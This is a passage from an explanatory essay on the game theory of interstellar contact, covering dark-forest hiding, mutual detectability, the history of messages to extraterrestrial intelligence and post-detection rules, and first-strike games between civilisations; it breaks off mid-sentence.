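The inequality can hold even if most civilisations are peaceful. In the example, nine out of ten could be. If only one in a hundred attacked, detection would add 0.007 to the chance of extinction, and hiding would be better than broadcasting once *M* exceeded about 1,590 times *G* + *H*. With one attacker in a thousand, the figure would be about 15,900. The required *M* rises in proportion as attackers become rarer, but hiding is still better if *M* is large enough.

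changkun points out that the danger of being found also grows with the number of other civilisations, if every one of them is a potential attacker. If ten civilisations detect the broadcaster and each independently has a 7% chance of destroying it, its chance of extinction is about 52%, and *M* needs to be only about 22 times *G* + *H*. However, a crowded galaxy might also offer more contact, and so a larger *G*.

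It is harder to explain why any civilisation would attack. In changkun's model, the chance π that another civilisation attacks regardless combines two possibilities, that it is already hostile or that it becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. If each has a 5% chance, π is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under 10%. So π can be positive even if no civilisation is hostile today. But the second possibility raises π only if a civilisation that gains the power to destroy others through a technological explosion also becomes willing to use it, which changkun acknowledges is an added assumption.

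Smith asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were hiding. A civilisation can hide and still attack, so universal hiding does not by itself reduce π to zero. It might if attacking revealed the attacker's position and potential attackers feared being found as much as everyone else. The share of attackers is a given input to the inequality, so the inequality cannot be used to determine whether fear would restrain them too.

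### How far this is a game

If a fixed share of civilisations are hostile, a detected civilisation is in danger even when all the peaceful ones hold their fire. It is in more danger if some of the peaceful ones attack out of fear. So if *M* is large enough to make hiding better in the first case, it is also large enough in the second, and hiding is a dominant strategy. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, also find that hiding is dominant in one of their games, where revealing a position invites destruction.

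Such a civilisation is deciding whether to protect itself against a danger, and it would make the same decision even if all the others were broadcasting. It is therefore hardly playing a game with its peaceful neighbours. Its silence is more stable than the silence in de Vladar's model, where broadcasting is safe if everybody does it, because here a broadcaster is no safer when others broadcast too.

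Broadcasting becomes the better choice if there are no attackers and everyone can be sure of it. Detection then adds nothing to the chance of extinction, so the left side of the inequality is zero and the advantage of broadcasting is *G* + *H*. In changkun's simulations, most civilisations keep broadcasting when none is hostile and contact is valuable enough. If peaceful civilisations cannot be sure that there are no attackers, they might still attack one another out of fear, and the danger of being found would then depend on what they expect of each other.

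Other civilisations' silence can also reduce *G*, the benefit of calling, because frightened civilisations may hear a message and decide not to answer. Suppose broadcasting brings a benefit of 10 when others are willing to talk and 1 when they are hiding, and that hiding lowers a civilisation's payoff by 1. With the detection chances and the added risk of 0.07 from the earlier example, a civilisation should hide from silent neighbours if *M* is above about 317, but from talkative ones only if *M* is above about 1,746.

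If *M* is below 317, everyone broadcasts, and if it is above 1,746, everyone hides. Between those values, each civilisation does best to match the others, so everyone hiding and everyone broadcasting are both equilibria. Civilisations hide because others are hiding only in this middle range. Above it, silence is still an equilibrium, but only because each civilisation has sufficient reason to hide whatever the others do.

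### When strength is the danger

Broadcasting may be dangerous even if no civilisation is hostile by nature. In Akhil Rao's 2016 blog post *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, the danger comes from differences in technology. Each civilisation has a level of technology and a stock of resources, and its well-being depends on the product of the two. Broadcasting is free and, in the version Rao analyses, always leads to contact, while a civilisation that stays silent is perfectly safe. Contact destroys the weaker civilisation if the other's technology is far enough ahead. If both survive, they divide their combined resources in proportion to their technology.

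A civilisation can therefore expect to gain from peaceful contact only if its ratio of technology to resources is above average. Suppose the average civilisation has one unit of each. A civilisation with two units of technology and one of resources would get two-thirds of the combined resources, or 1.33 units, when it met an average neighbour. One with one unit of technology and two of resources would get half of the combined three units, leaving it with 1.5 instead of 2, so it would have nothing to gain by broadcasting even if contact were completely safe.

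The first civilisation still has to weigh that gain against the risk. Rao assumes technology follows an exponential distribution, in which most civilisations are fairly backward and a few are far ahead. If a lead of one unit is fatal, this civilisation has about a 5% chance of meeting a neighbour advanced enough to destroy it. Let well-being be the square root of technology times resources, so each further gain matters less, and let extinction count as zero. Staying quiet is then worth 1.41 and broadcasting about 1.55, so the civilisation should broadcast.

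Rao concludes that a species should never broadcast if nothing is worse than annihilation, and derives this from the assumption that well-being falls infinitely steeply as technology or resources approach zero. That assumption is too weak, because the conclusion requires annihilation to be infinitely bad. In the example, well-being is a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero, yet the civilisation broadcasts. It would do better to stay silent, though, if extinction brought a further finite loss of about 2.8, roughly twice the value of its present position.

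Rao's model is also more a decision problem than a game, since a civilisation compares its own technology and resources with the average without having to predict what others will choose. Unless extinction is infinitely bad, some civilisations will broadcast and others will not. Those that do will tend to be advanced and short of resources. Rao advises humanity to be careful, because a civilisation that knows nothing about the others has a 63% chance of being below average in technology. That figure comes from assuming that technology levels follow an exponential distribution, in which a few very advanced civilisations pull up the average. Rao chose this distribution because it adds the least to what the model already assumes, and no evidence about real civilisations supports it.

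The danger may also depend on what the listener believes. In a two-party Bayesian game by Kwan Hong Tan (2026), as Dam describes it, a civilisation that receives a signal attacks only above a threshold set by both parties' characteristics. A broadcaster's risk could then be negligible with one neighbour and severe with another, depending on which side of the threshold each fell.

### How bad extinction has to be

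The inequality always favours hiding if *M* is large enough. Suppose broadcasting raised the chance of detection by one in a billion, and detection raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If *M* had no upper limit, a civilisation should accept any finite loss to avoid broadcasting. By the same reasoning, it should switch off its radars, darken its cities and abandon any project that could conceivably attract attention. The argument seems suspect because it justifies all these measures whatever the evidence.

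Liu's first axiom does not require the very large *M* in changkun's model, which is an additional assumption. changkun reads the axiom as a ranking of outcomes, in which a civilisation prefers any outcome where it survives to any where it does not. This ranking does not determine how much risk a civilisation should take. Suppose its other gains and losses never amount to more than 10 either way. The worst outcome with survival is then worth −10 and the best without it is worth 10 − *M*, so any *M* above 20 gives the right ranking. But if *G* + *H* is 1, hiding is the better choice in the earlier example only when *M* is above 159. A civilisation with an *M* of 21 would therefore satisfy the axiom and still accept the 0.63% risk of broadcasting.

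Even an enormous *M* can favour broadcasting, because contact might help a civilisation survive, for instance by bringing a warning about a natural disaster or a dangerous technology. If broadcasting lowered the chance of extinction by 1% in this way and raised it by 0.63% through the danger of attack, a civilisation that cared only about survival should broadcast. A larger *M* would strengthen that conclusion. When *M* is very large, the choice depends entirely on which of these two small probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

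Defenders of the argument can reply that *M* does not need to be infinite. Extinction is permanent and takes away a civilisation's whole future, so it is not extreme to assume a loss thousands of times the benefit of a conversation. In the earlier example, a loss 159 times the benefit was enough to favour silence. This defence is reasonable as long as the chances of detection and attack are not tiny, but it makes the conclusion depend on estimates of those chances.

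changkun accepts that the conclusions soften considerably if a civilisation trades survival against other goods at a finite rate. It may be willing to run some risk for the sake of knowledge, beauty or moral principle. The question is then how much extra risk of extinction it would accept in order to gain the benefit of contact and avoid the cost of hiding. In the example, it should broadcast if it would accept more than 0.63%, and otherwise hide. A civilisation with a limit of 1% has an *M* of 100 times *G* + *H* and broadcasts, while one with a limit of 0.1% has an *M* of 1,000 times *G* + *H* and hides.

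Small changes in the estimates can reverse the choice. If the difference in the chance of detection were a tenth as large, broadcasting would add only 0.063% to the chance of extinction, and the more cautious of these two civilisations would broadcast too.

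## The opposing view: some civilisation has reason to transmit

In the arguments from cost and from fear, a civilisation knows nothing about who might be listening. Critics reply that two civilisations can learn something about each other through astronomy before either transmits, and can use it to work out which should transmit first.

### Searching as a coordination problem

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two people should try to find each other in New York without communicating. Guessing where the other person will expect to meet works far better than wandering at random, and a famous landmark at noon is a good guess. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, reports that an American television programme staged this search in 2006. The players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times Square.

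A choice that stands out in this way is a focal point, or Schelling point. It determines which option the players choose when the payoffs alone do not. In the earlier game with two radio frequencies, for example, both civilisations would pick whichever was the obvious choice. Schelling's own interstellar example came from Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who proposed in 1959 that astronomers listen at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, where hydrogen emits radio waves.

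New Yorkers share a city, but Wright points out that we can be sure of sharing very little with another species. Physics is the usual candidate. Max Planck built a set of units from the constants of nature and wrote in 1900 that they would keep their meaning for extraterrestrial cultures. Wright starts from Planck's unit of energy and multiplies it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant, a pure number close to 1/137. This gives a series of frequencies, including one in visible light and another in the microwave band at about 26 gigahertz. But a physicist who wrote Planck's constant in its other common form, or started from the charge of the quark instead of the electron, would get a different series. Every plausible alternative weakens a focal point. Two civilisations choosing at random among 20 equally natural frequencies would match only one time in 20.

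Frequency matters less than it used to, because a modern receiver can search billions of channels at once, but direction and timing are still a problem. Zaitsev, in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, describes a scheme by Peter Makovetsky that used the August 1975 nova in Cygnus to coordinate timing. Anyone in the galaxy could see the explosion, and Makovetsky calculated when each nearby star should send and listen. Another natural time for contact is the midpoint of Earth's transit across the Sun, as seen by a distant observer. Vidal and colleagues mention a team that watched the part of the sky from which the transit is visible for about 24 hours and found nothing of interest.

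In Schelling's New York problem, the two players meet if both walk to the same landmark. In SETI, two civilisations can both listen at the right frequency, direction and time and still hear nothing if neither transmits, so they also need a focal point for who sends.

### Kerins's four laws

The astronomer Eamonn Kerins proposes one in *Mutual detectability*. The proposal consists of four laws:

1. **Mutuality.** Two civilisations have a better chance of communicating if each has evidence that points to the existence of both.
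2. **Symmetry.** If they have the same type of evidence, each can judge how strong the other's is.
3. **Opportunity.** They should choose targets using evidence that both can recognise, and should count only what depends on the source itself, not on the observer's instruments. Kerins calls this common denominator information.
4. **Superiority.** The onus to transmit falls on the side that has the better common denominator information about the other.

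Under the law of opportunity, advanced civilisations should ignore much of what they know when choosing where to signal. Suppose one of them has detected pollution in Earth's air, but astronomers on Earth have no reason to notice its planet. It can be confident that we exist, but we are unlikely to be looking its way, so we would probably miss its message. It would do better to signal to planets whose inhabitants could have found it by simple means.

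Kerins proposes the law of superiority as an answer to the SETI paradox, in which everyone listens and nobody sends. It holds that if both sides want contact equally to begin with, the side with better evidence has more incentive to make contact. Each side can work out which of them that is, so they can settle who sends and who listens without communicating. Wright, quoted in Physics World's *'Mutual detectability' will improve the search for extraterrestrial civilizations*, describes this as breaking "the symmetry that keeps us all from transmitting".

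### Who should call whom

Kerins uses transits as an example, in which a planet passes in front of its star and dims it slightly. Observers can see Earth transit the Sun only from the Earth Transit Zone, a narrow band of sky around the plane of Earth's orbit. (Zaitsev's criteria for choosing targets already favoured stars near that plane.) If a planet in this zone also transits its own star as seen from Earth, each side can make the same measurement of the other.

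The measurement is the total starlight that the planet blocks in a year. Distance drops out of the comparison because it is the same in both directions. Let *L* be the star's luminosity, *R*ₛ its radius and *R*ₚ the planet's radius, with the Sun and Earth as units. The blocked light is then the product of three things:

- the star's luminosity, *L*
- the share of the star's disc that the planet covers, *R*ₚ²/*R*ₛ²
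- the share of the year that the planet spends in transit, which is proportional to the star's radius divided by the size of the orbit

A planet as warm as Earth orbits at a distance of about √*L*, so the last of these is *R*ₛ/√*L*. Multiplying them gives a signal strength, relative to Earth's, of

*S* = *R*ₚ²√*L* / *R*ₛ

If *S* is below 1, the planet's inhabitants have better information about Earth than we have about them, and the onus is on them to transmit. A star's radius grows only slowly with its luminosity, roughly as *L* to the power 0.2, so the break-even planet radius, where *S* equals 1, is about *L*^(−1/7).

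| Star | Luminosity (Suns) | Break-even radius (Earths) | Who should send if the planet is Earth-sized |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (a red dwarf) | 0.08 | 1.43 | Its inhabitants |
| G2 (like the Sun) | 1 | 1 | Evenly split |
| A0 (hot and bright) | 25 | 0.63 | Humanity |

In the text, Kerins quotes slightly different thresholds of 1.5 for the red dwarf and 0.8 for a star of about 20 Suns, for which the rule gives 0.65. The differences hardly affect the argument. An Earth-sized planet of the red dwarf has an *S* of about 0.47, so its inhabitants would get a signal from Earth roughly twice as strong as the one Earth gets from them.

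Stars more massive than the Sun are about ten times rarer than less massive ones, and stars brighter than about 20 Suns burn out within about a billion years, perhaps too soon for a civilisation to develop. So in most pairs that include Earth, the onus to transmit would be on the other civilisation. Kerins concludes that humanity can listen to such planets with a clear conscience, and that universal silence is an unstable equilibrium.

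The known planets do not yet support this. Kerins examined 74 transiting planets with temperatures within 30% of Earth's and found only one in the Earth Transit Zone, K2-155 d, which orbits a red dwarf about 200 light-years away. Its *S* is 3.3, so the onus is on humanity in the only available case.

Kerins attributes the lack of other cases to incomplete surveys and expects a thousand or more to turn up. Most of these would have to orbit red dwarfs. The zone contains up to about 100,000 stars of types G and K, which are like the Sun or somewhat cooler. Kerins cites a rate of 0.015 close Earth analogues per star, and about 1% of these planets would have orbits that line up with Earth, which gives only about 15. Each red dwarf may have ten times as many suitable planets, but the zone would still have to contain about 600,000 red dwarfs to supply a thousand.

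### When an onus becomes a best reply

An onus to transmit is a duty, and a civilisation may do better by neglecting it. The claim in *Mutual detectability* that silence is unstable needs a payoff table, which the paper does not include.

Suppose contact is worth *R* to each of two civilisations, whichever of them starts it, where *R* allows for the long wait. Suppose also that listeners reply and that sending lowers the sender's utility by *c*. Civilisation A, which has the better evidence, estimates a 2% chance that its message would get an answer, while B estimates a 0.5% chance for its own. If *R* is 100, sending into silence brings an expected benefit of 2 to A and 0.5 to B, before subtracting *c*.

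| Cost of sending | A's gain from breaking the silence | B's gain from breaking the silence | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −2.5 | Both stay silent |
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 | A sends and B listens |
| 0.2 | +1.8 | +0.3 | Either one sends and the other listens |

Kerins's reasoning fits best when the cost is 1. B will never transmit, A knows this, and A does better to transmit than to wait, so the silence breaks because their evidence is unequal. With a cost of 3, A has the onus to transmit but stays silent anyway. With a cost of 0.2, silence would be unstable even if A and B had equal evidence, because either would gain by ending it. Each may still wait for the other to transmit, and the law of superiority helps by acting as a focal point that makes A the one to do it.

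If a message benefited only its receiver, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, no amount of evidence about the receiver would make sending worthwhile.

It is also doubtful that a stronger transit signal makes an answer more likely, because signal strength determines how easily astronomers can study a planet, not how likely the planet is to be inhabited. A civilisation with excellent telescopes may be able to estimate that likelihood from much better evidence than transits. Kerins grants that a civilisation only a century ahead of us might know essentially every planet in its neighbourhood, but replies that civilisations probably don't go on searching for others long after that stage. But if A and B have similar chances of an answer, the transit rule is only a convention about whose turn it is. Such a convention is useful when the drawbacks of sending are small enough that somebody would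 do it anyway, but it gives nobody a reason to send when the drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

The rule can fail even as a convention. Kerins mentions that a civilisation might instead measure the light that a planet's atmosphere could block, which grows with the planet's radius rather than the square of the radius, and thinks this would probably do no harm. But a planet of 1.8 Earth radii around the red dwarf in the table scores 1.5 by the light its disc blocks, which puts the onus to transmit on Earth, and 0.85 by the atmospheric measure, which puts it on the planet. If its inhabitants used the first measure and we used the second, each side would wait for the other.

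Danger is a bigger difficulty, which Kerins deliberately sets aside. Let *f* again be the share of civilisations that are friendly, and *E* the loss to a sender exploited by a hostile one. Getting noticed is then worth *fR* − (1 − *f*)*E* on average. With *R* at 100 and *E* at 1,000, that is 89 if 99% are friendly, but −10 if 90% are. In the second case, A's better evidence is a reason to keep quiet, because the surer A is that somebody is there, the more it expects to lose by calling. Mutual detectability is therefore a good reason to transmit despite the cost, at least when the cost is moderate, but it doesn't overcome the fear of hostile civilisations.

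### What humanity has sent

Only one civilisation's behaviour is open to inspection. The best-known deliberate transmissions are these:

| Date | Message | Target |
|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Arecibo message | M13, a star cluster about 24,000 light-years away |
| May to July 1999 | Cosmic Call 1 | Four Sun-like stars |
| August and September 2001 | Teen Age Message | Six Sun-like stars |
| July 2003 | Cosmic Call 2 | Five Sun-like stars |
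| 2008 | A Message From Earth | The planet Gliese 581c |
| October 2017 and May 2018 | Sónar Calling GJ273b | The planet Luyten b, 12.4 light-years away |

The entries up to 2003 come from Zaitsev, who took part in all but the first. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) is the source for the 2008 message, and *List of interstellar radio messages* is the source for the two messages to Luyten b.

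The number of messages sent depends on what counts as a message. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts 14 "systematic messages" between 1962 and 2018. In 1962 Soviet engineers bounced three words in Morse code off Venus, including "USSR" and "Lenin", and the signals continued into interstellar space. AIP (2026) describes this as a radar test and not, strictly speaking, an attempt at communication, but the historian Gabriela Rădulescu argues that it belongs to a Soviet tradition of sending messages into deep space.

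In Zaitsev's comparison, the four transmission projects up to 2003 total 37 hours, less than 1% of the time spent searching. One would expect a large imbalance under the free-riding model, but also in a species where hardly anybody has thought about the matter. The ratio alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and one species is a very small sample.

On average, each star on the 1999, 2001 and 2003 target lists was sent one to four hours of signal, once. To notice it, somebody there would need a large radio telescope pointed at the Sun during the few hours when it arrived. A galaxy full of civilisations that behaved like humanity would therefore seem silent to nearly all of them, even though none had settled on silence as its best reply. This is awkward for an equilibrium explanation, because occasional, half-hearted transmissions could make the sky seem almost as quiet.

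Humanity's record also casts doubt on treating a civilisation as a single player. Small teams with access to a powerful dish decided to transmit, and nobody weighed the costs and benefits for the species. If other civilisations are similar, each stays silent only if everyone in it who has a transmitter holds back, which is harder to sustain than one sensible choice by a government.

The lack of an answer is not yet evidence of anything, because none of the messages in the table has reached its target. A reply from Luyten b could not arrive before about 2042.

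### The dispute over sending

Zaitsev denies that messages make Earth much less safe. He argues that any civilisation able to travel here would have noticed the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere long ago, and would be about a million times more likely to detect the radars that astronomers use to track asteroids than to detect a message. If he is right, the increase in the chance of detection in the inequality for hiding is close to zero. But messages would then seem pointless, since they would barely increase the chance of friendly contact either.

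The argument for transmitting can still hold if civilisations powerful enough to attack can find Earth unaided, while those at humanity's level would notice only a signal aimed straight at them. A message would then reach the harmless ones without revealing Earth to the dangerous ones. The argument fails if some civilisations are strong enough to do damage and able to pick up a message, but have so far overlooked Earth.

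Zaitsev also believes that isolation is itself dangerous, and that a civilisation forbidden to send messages may lose interest in everything and die out. There is no evidence for this. If it were true, sending would benefit the sender even if nobody answered, and if the benefit were large enough, sending would be a dominant strategy.

Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, makes a more strategic argument. As Vidal and colleagues summarise it, other civilisations may be unwilling to transmit until somebody contacts them first. Listeners who reply can make universal silence unstable, as in the variation on de Vladar's model. But we can't tell whether our galaxy has such listeners, because it would look the same as one without them until somebody transmitted.

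Zaitsev attributes the quiet sky to timidity, but Brin suggests in Cato Unbound that if older and wiser civilisations are all keeping quiet, they may know something we don't, so anyone who wants to start broadcasting bears a heavy burden of proof. Both readings assume that other civilisations exist and have chosen silence. Brin's reading also allows silence to persist without good reason. If every new civilisation takes its elders' silence as a warning and stays quiet, its own silence becomes a warning to the next, and a galaxy could remain silent for ever without anyone in it having had independent evidence of danger.

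Brin's main complaint, though, is that a few enthusiasts have no right to speak for humanity without a wide public discussion first, and he resigned from SETI committees over the issue. Vidal and colleagues add that the senders cannot take responsibility for consequences that may arrive hundreds or thousands of years later. John Gertz published another critique of METI in 2016, which *Mutual detectability* cites alongside Cortellesi's defence of METI.

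Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute replies that such a discussion could end only in a permanent ban, because if the worst outcome is lethal, people will find no level of risk acceptable, however small. Treating extinction as an unlimited loss leads to the same result. Brin points to genetics, where researchers paused their work to study the risks, adopted safety rules and then carried on. The comparison is somewhat too optimistic about METI, because geneticists could test many of their fears in a laboratory, while the only way to test how aliens react to a message is to send one.

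Iván Almár proposed the San Marino scale at a conference in San Marino in 2005 to help quantify the risk of transmitting. It rates transmissions from 1 to 10 by adding two numbers. One is the logarithm of the signal's strength relative to the background, so a signal 100 times stronger than the background scores 2 on this part. The other depends on the signal's character, including its content and duration. Zaitsev objects that the Richter scale measures earthquakes that have happened, while the San Marino scale ranks far-fetched consequences. That is a little unfair, since a signal's strength and duration can be measured, but they determine only how noticeable it is. The scale leaves out the chance that whoever notices the signal is hostile, which is the part of the risk people disagree about.

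### Rules for replying, none for calling

In 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first declaration on what to do after detecting an extraterrestrial signal. The declaration asked scientists not to answer before international consultations. A 1995 draft dealt with sending messages and, according to Zaitsev, would have required the United Nations General Assembly to approve the decision.

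The academy revised the declaration in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, report that the clause on replies was among the points still in dispute. A draft from October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 text, and one from August 2025 had milder wording. Under the next draft, from September, nobody should reply until the consultations were over.

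That sentence is in the final version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) called this the "No Reply" consensus when it announced the declaration four days later. However, a footnote says the declaration does not cover METI carried out before a confirmed detection. Vidal and colleagues likewise find that no policy guides or limits such transmissions, so there is no moratorium. In *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026), Vakoch pointed out the exclusion and said that attempts at first contact should go ahead in the meantime.

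Under the guidelines, anyone with a suitable dish is therefore free to call strangers, but scientists who hear from a known civilisation should hold back their answer. If other civilisations have similar rules, calling them is less rewarding. In the example with A and B, if half of all consultations ended in a decision not to reply, A's chance of an answer would fall from 2% to 1%. At a cost of 1, A would no longer gain by breaking the silence.

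## Whether being found leads to attack

Being found is dangerous only if civilisations attack those they find. The inequality for hiding can hold even if only a few attack regardless. Liu argues further that even peaceful civilisations would attack out of fear. To see whether they would, we need to analyse the game between two civilisations that have located each other.

### To strike or to wait

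In changkun's game, each civilisation either strikes first or waits. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target, *r* the chance that the other side strikes, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the loss from launching a strike.

A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, which has a probability of *rq*. A civilisation that strikes runs a different risk. Its strike fails with probability 1 − *q*, and the failure gives it away, so the target strikes back and succeeds with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are:

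- Waiting: −*rqM*
- Striking: −(1 − *q*)*qM* − *K*

Striking is better when *rqM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Dividing by *qM* gives

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*)

The right-hand side is how likely an attack must be before a civilisation that would prefer peace should strike first. As *M* grows, this threshold falls towards 1 − *q* but never below it, because striking also carries a risk of extinction. If 70% of strikes succeed, for example, a peaceful civilisation should not strike when it puts the chance of being attacked below 30%, however bad extinction would be. The decision to hide has no such limit, because a large enough *M* can outweigh any doubt about the danger.

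With *q* at 0.7 and a negligible *K*, one civilisation's chance of extinction is:

| | Other waits | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0% | 70% |
| It strikes | 21% | 21% |

This is a stag hunt, in which waiting corresponds to hunting stag and striking to hunting hare.

### Two equilibria after detection

Suppose π, the chance that the other side strikes regardless, is 0.1. If all peaceful civilisations wait, *r* is 0.1, so waiting carries a 7% risk of extinction and striking carries 21%. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium. If they all strike, *r* is 1, which raises the risk from waiting to 70% and leaves the risk from striking at 21%, so mutual striking is also an equilibrium.

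If only a share *a* of peaceful civilisations strike, *r* is 0.1 + 0.9*a*, which reaches the threshold of 0.3 when *a* is about 0.22. A peaceful civilisation should therefore strike if it believes more than about 22% of the other peaceful ones would.

Striking is also risk-dominant, because *r* is 0.55 if a peaceful neighbour is equally likely to strike or wait, well above 0.3. Striking is risk-dominant whenever *q* is greater than (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 here.

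If π rises to 0.35, restraint stops being an equilibrium. Even if no peaceful civilisation strikes, waiting carries a 24.5% risk, compared with 21% for striking. Mutual striking is then the only equilibrium.

When both equilibria exist, small errors in judgement can determine which one occurs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved this in 1993 for two-player games of this kind, and changkun checked it for this one. Suppose π is 0.1 and each civilisation has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*. If *q* is above 0.9, striking is better even if every peaceful neighbour waits. A civilisation whose estimate is just under 0.9 should also strike, because its neighbour's estimate may be just over 0.9, in which case the neighbour will strike. The same reasoning then applies to successively lower estimates. When *q* is close to zero, a strike is too unlikely to work to be worth making, and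 similar reasoning extends restraint to successively higher estimates. The two ranges meet at 0.45, where a civilisation is indifferent if it thinks its neighbour's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so at 0.7 both civilisations strike.

That result holds only if two civilisations with no prior contact follow the same long chain of reasoning and know how each other's estimates might be wrong.

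### What the payoffs take for granted

In these payoffs, a civilisation that strikes faces a 21% risk of extinction whether or not the other side also strikes. This assumes that its own strike lands first, which cannot be true for both sides. If each side is equally likely to land the first strike, a civilisation that strikes at another striker has a 45.5% chance of extinction, halfway between 21% and 70%. The threshold then rises from 0.30 to about 0.46, and the tipping share from 22% to 40%, so striking is still narrowly risk-dominant.

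Distance further weakens the case for striking first. If two civilisations are 50 light-years apart, a weapon takes at least 50 years to arrive, and destroying the enemy does not stop weapons it has already launched. A first strike can therefore prevent only attacks that the enemy would have launched at least 50 years later, after the strike landed. This makes the fear of an imminent attack a poor reason to strike another star system. The objection does not apply to Liu's technological explosion, where the fear is of what a neighbour may become.

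The game also assumes that each side has located the other. In one of changkun's simulations, a hundred civilisations inherit strategies from the survivors, 10% are hostile and 70% of strikes succeed. At these values, striking is risk-dominant once two civilisations have found each other, but it fell to 2% or less among the peaceful ones in all twelve runs. Detection was rarely mutual, so strikers mostly killed civilisations that had not found them and posed no immediate threat, while failed strikes and exposure harmed the strikers more than striking helped them. Striking lasted only when 30% of civilisations were hostile, 95% of strikes succeeded and no other civilisation could see the strikes.

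### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Liu's chain of suspicion seems to make all these numbers irrelevant, because each further step of fearing the other side's fear seems to add to the danger. Suppose that at every step the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike equals the current estimate of the chance of attack. Starting from π = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.19, then to 0.271, and it eventually approaches certainty, as it does for any π above zero.

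changkun originally made this argument and corrected it in September 2026. The arithmetic is right, but a peaceful civilisation strikes only if its fear exceeds its threshold. If every threshold is 0.3, a fear of 0.1 makes nobody strike. There is then nothing to raise the estimate at the next step, and it stays at 0.1 however many steps anyone thinks through. If π is 0.35, everyone's threshold is passed at once and the estimate jumps to 1.

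When thresholds differ, the chain can do either, or stop partway. The examples in this table all start from π = 0.1:

| Thresholds of peaceful civilisations | Successive estimates of *r* | Where the chain ends |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.3 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.6 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 | 1 |
| Half evenly spread from 0 to 0.6, half never strike | 0.10, 0.18, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.40 |

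In the second row, a few nervous civilisations would strike even if they felt almost no fear. They alarm slightly calmer ones, which alarm others in turn. In the third row, enough civilisations never strike, perhaps because they have no usable weapons, that the alarm stops spreading.

Fear therefore grows to certainty only if the base threat already exceeds a threshold that all civilisations share, or if their thresholds are spread so that nothing halts the chain. In the second case, some civilisation must be willing to strike at very little provocation. It would need weapons that almost never fail, because a threshold cannot be lower than 1 − *q*.

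### The Hobbesian trap

Two parties are in a Hobbesian trap when both would prefer peace but attack because each fears that the other will attack first. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that contact between civilisations could lead to one. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from use in a context, so learning an unknown language requires watching its speakers and interacting with them. Civilisations that only exchange signals share no context, and so cannot really communicate. Fear then pushes both towards attacking, the risk-dominant choice, which may destroy them both. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that it would be dangerous to spread knowledge of another civilisation's location.

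Their game-theoretic analysis is informal, and according to Dam it takes over a two-player game of the Cold War in which war is risk-dominant. The failure to communicate does not itself make war risk-dominant. In changkun's game with π at 0.1, if only 40% of strikes succeeded, waiting would be risk-dominant between civilisations that could not understand a word of each other's messages. Nor would a perfect translation settle matters, since promises of peace are easy to fake. (Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that unseen onlookers might keep both sides out of the trap.)

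In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) test the idea by simulation. Two civilisations advance at different rates, and either can destroy the other if it is the stronger one and the other is within reach. At each step, one of them attacks, hides or does nothing. A civilisation's payoff falls by 1 if it is destroyed. Its payoff also falls if it attacks, by an amount that mostly represents moral reluctance. A first-order reasoner assumes that the other civilisation acts at random, and a second-order reasoner assumes that the other is a first-order reasoner.

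The most relevant experiments concern a strong civilisation that thinks a weaker one may overtake it. Americans who advocated a preventive strike on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, before it had a substantial nuclear arsenal, were in a similar position. The strong civilisation behaved as follows:

| Cost of attacking | First-order reasoner | Second-order reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | Always attacks | Always attacks |
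| 0.1 for both | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken | Never attacks |
| 0.1, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's cost is 0 | Not tested | Attacks up to about 23% of the time |

The strong civilisation was more peaceful when it considered how its neighbour reasoned. A first-order reasoner treats the neighbour as something that may attack at random, so it fears the neighbour as soon as the neighbour is strong enough to be a threat. A second-order reasoner sees that a neighbour with some moral reluctance would gain nothing by attacking a civilisation it had already overtaken. Attacks returned only when the neighbour's motives were in doubt. This fits the analysis of the chain of suspicion, in which extra levels of reasoning do not create fear by themselves.

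The evidence for the last result is weak, because the figure of 23% has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points. The weaker civilisation's response is clearer. It hid between 31% and 50% of the time when motives were in doubt, with margins of error of about 20 points, and at most 8% of the time when they were not. Doubt about motives therefore did more to encourage hiding than attacking, even though the model favours attackers, since its attacks arrive instantly, always destroy a weaker target and provoke no revenge.

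### When several civilisations could strike

A broadcaster may reveal itself to many civilisations at once. According to Dam, Navarro and Pereau treat attacking it as a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains if somebody acts but whoever acts gains less. Suppose *N* civilisations have located the same target, each gains *V* if anyone destroys it, and any that attacks gives up *K* to launch.

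In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each civilisation is indifferent between launching and leaving it to the others. Launching yields *V* − *K*. Holding back yields *V* unless nobody else launches, so the two are equal when the chance that none of the others launches is *K*/*V*. The chance that nobody at all launches is then (*K*/*V*) to the power *N*/(*N* − 1). As *N* grows, this approaches *K*/*V*, and the chance that someone launches approaches 1 − *K*/*V*. If *K* is a fifth of *V*, the figures are:

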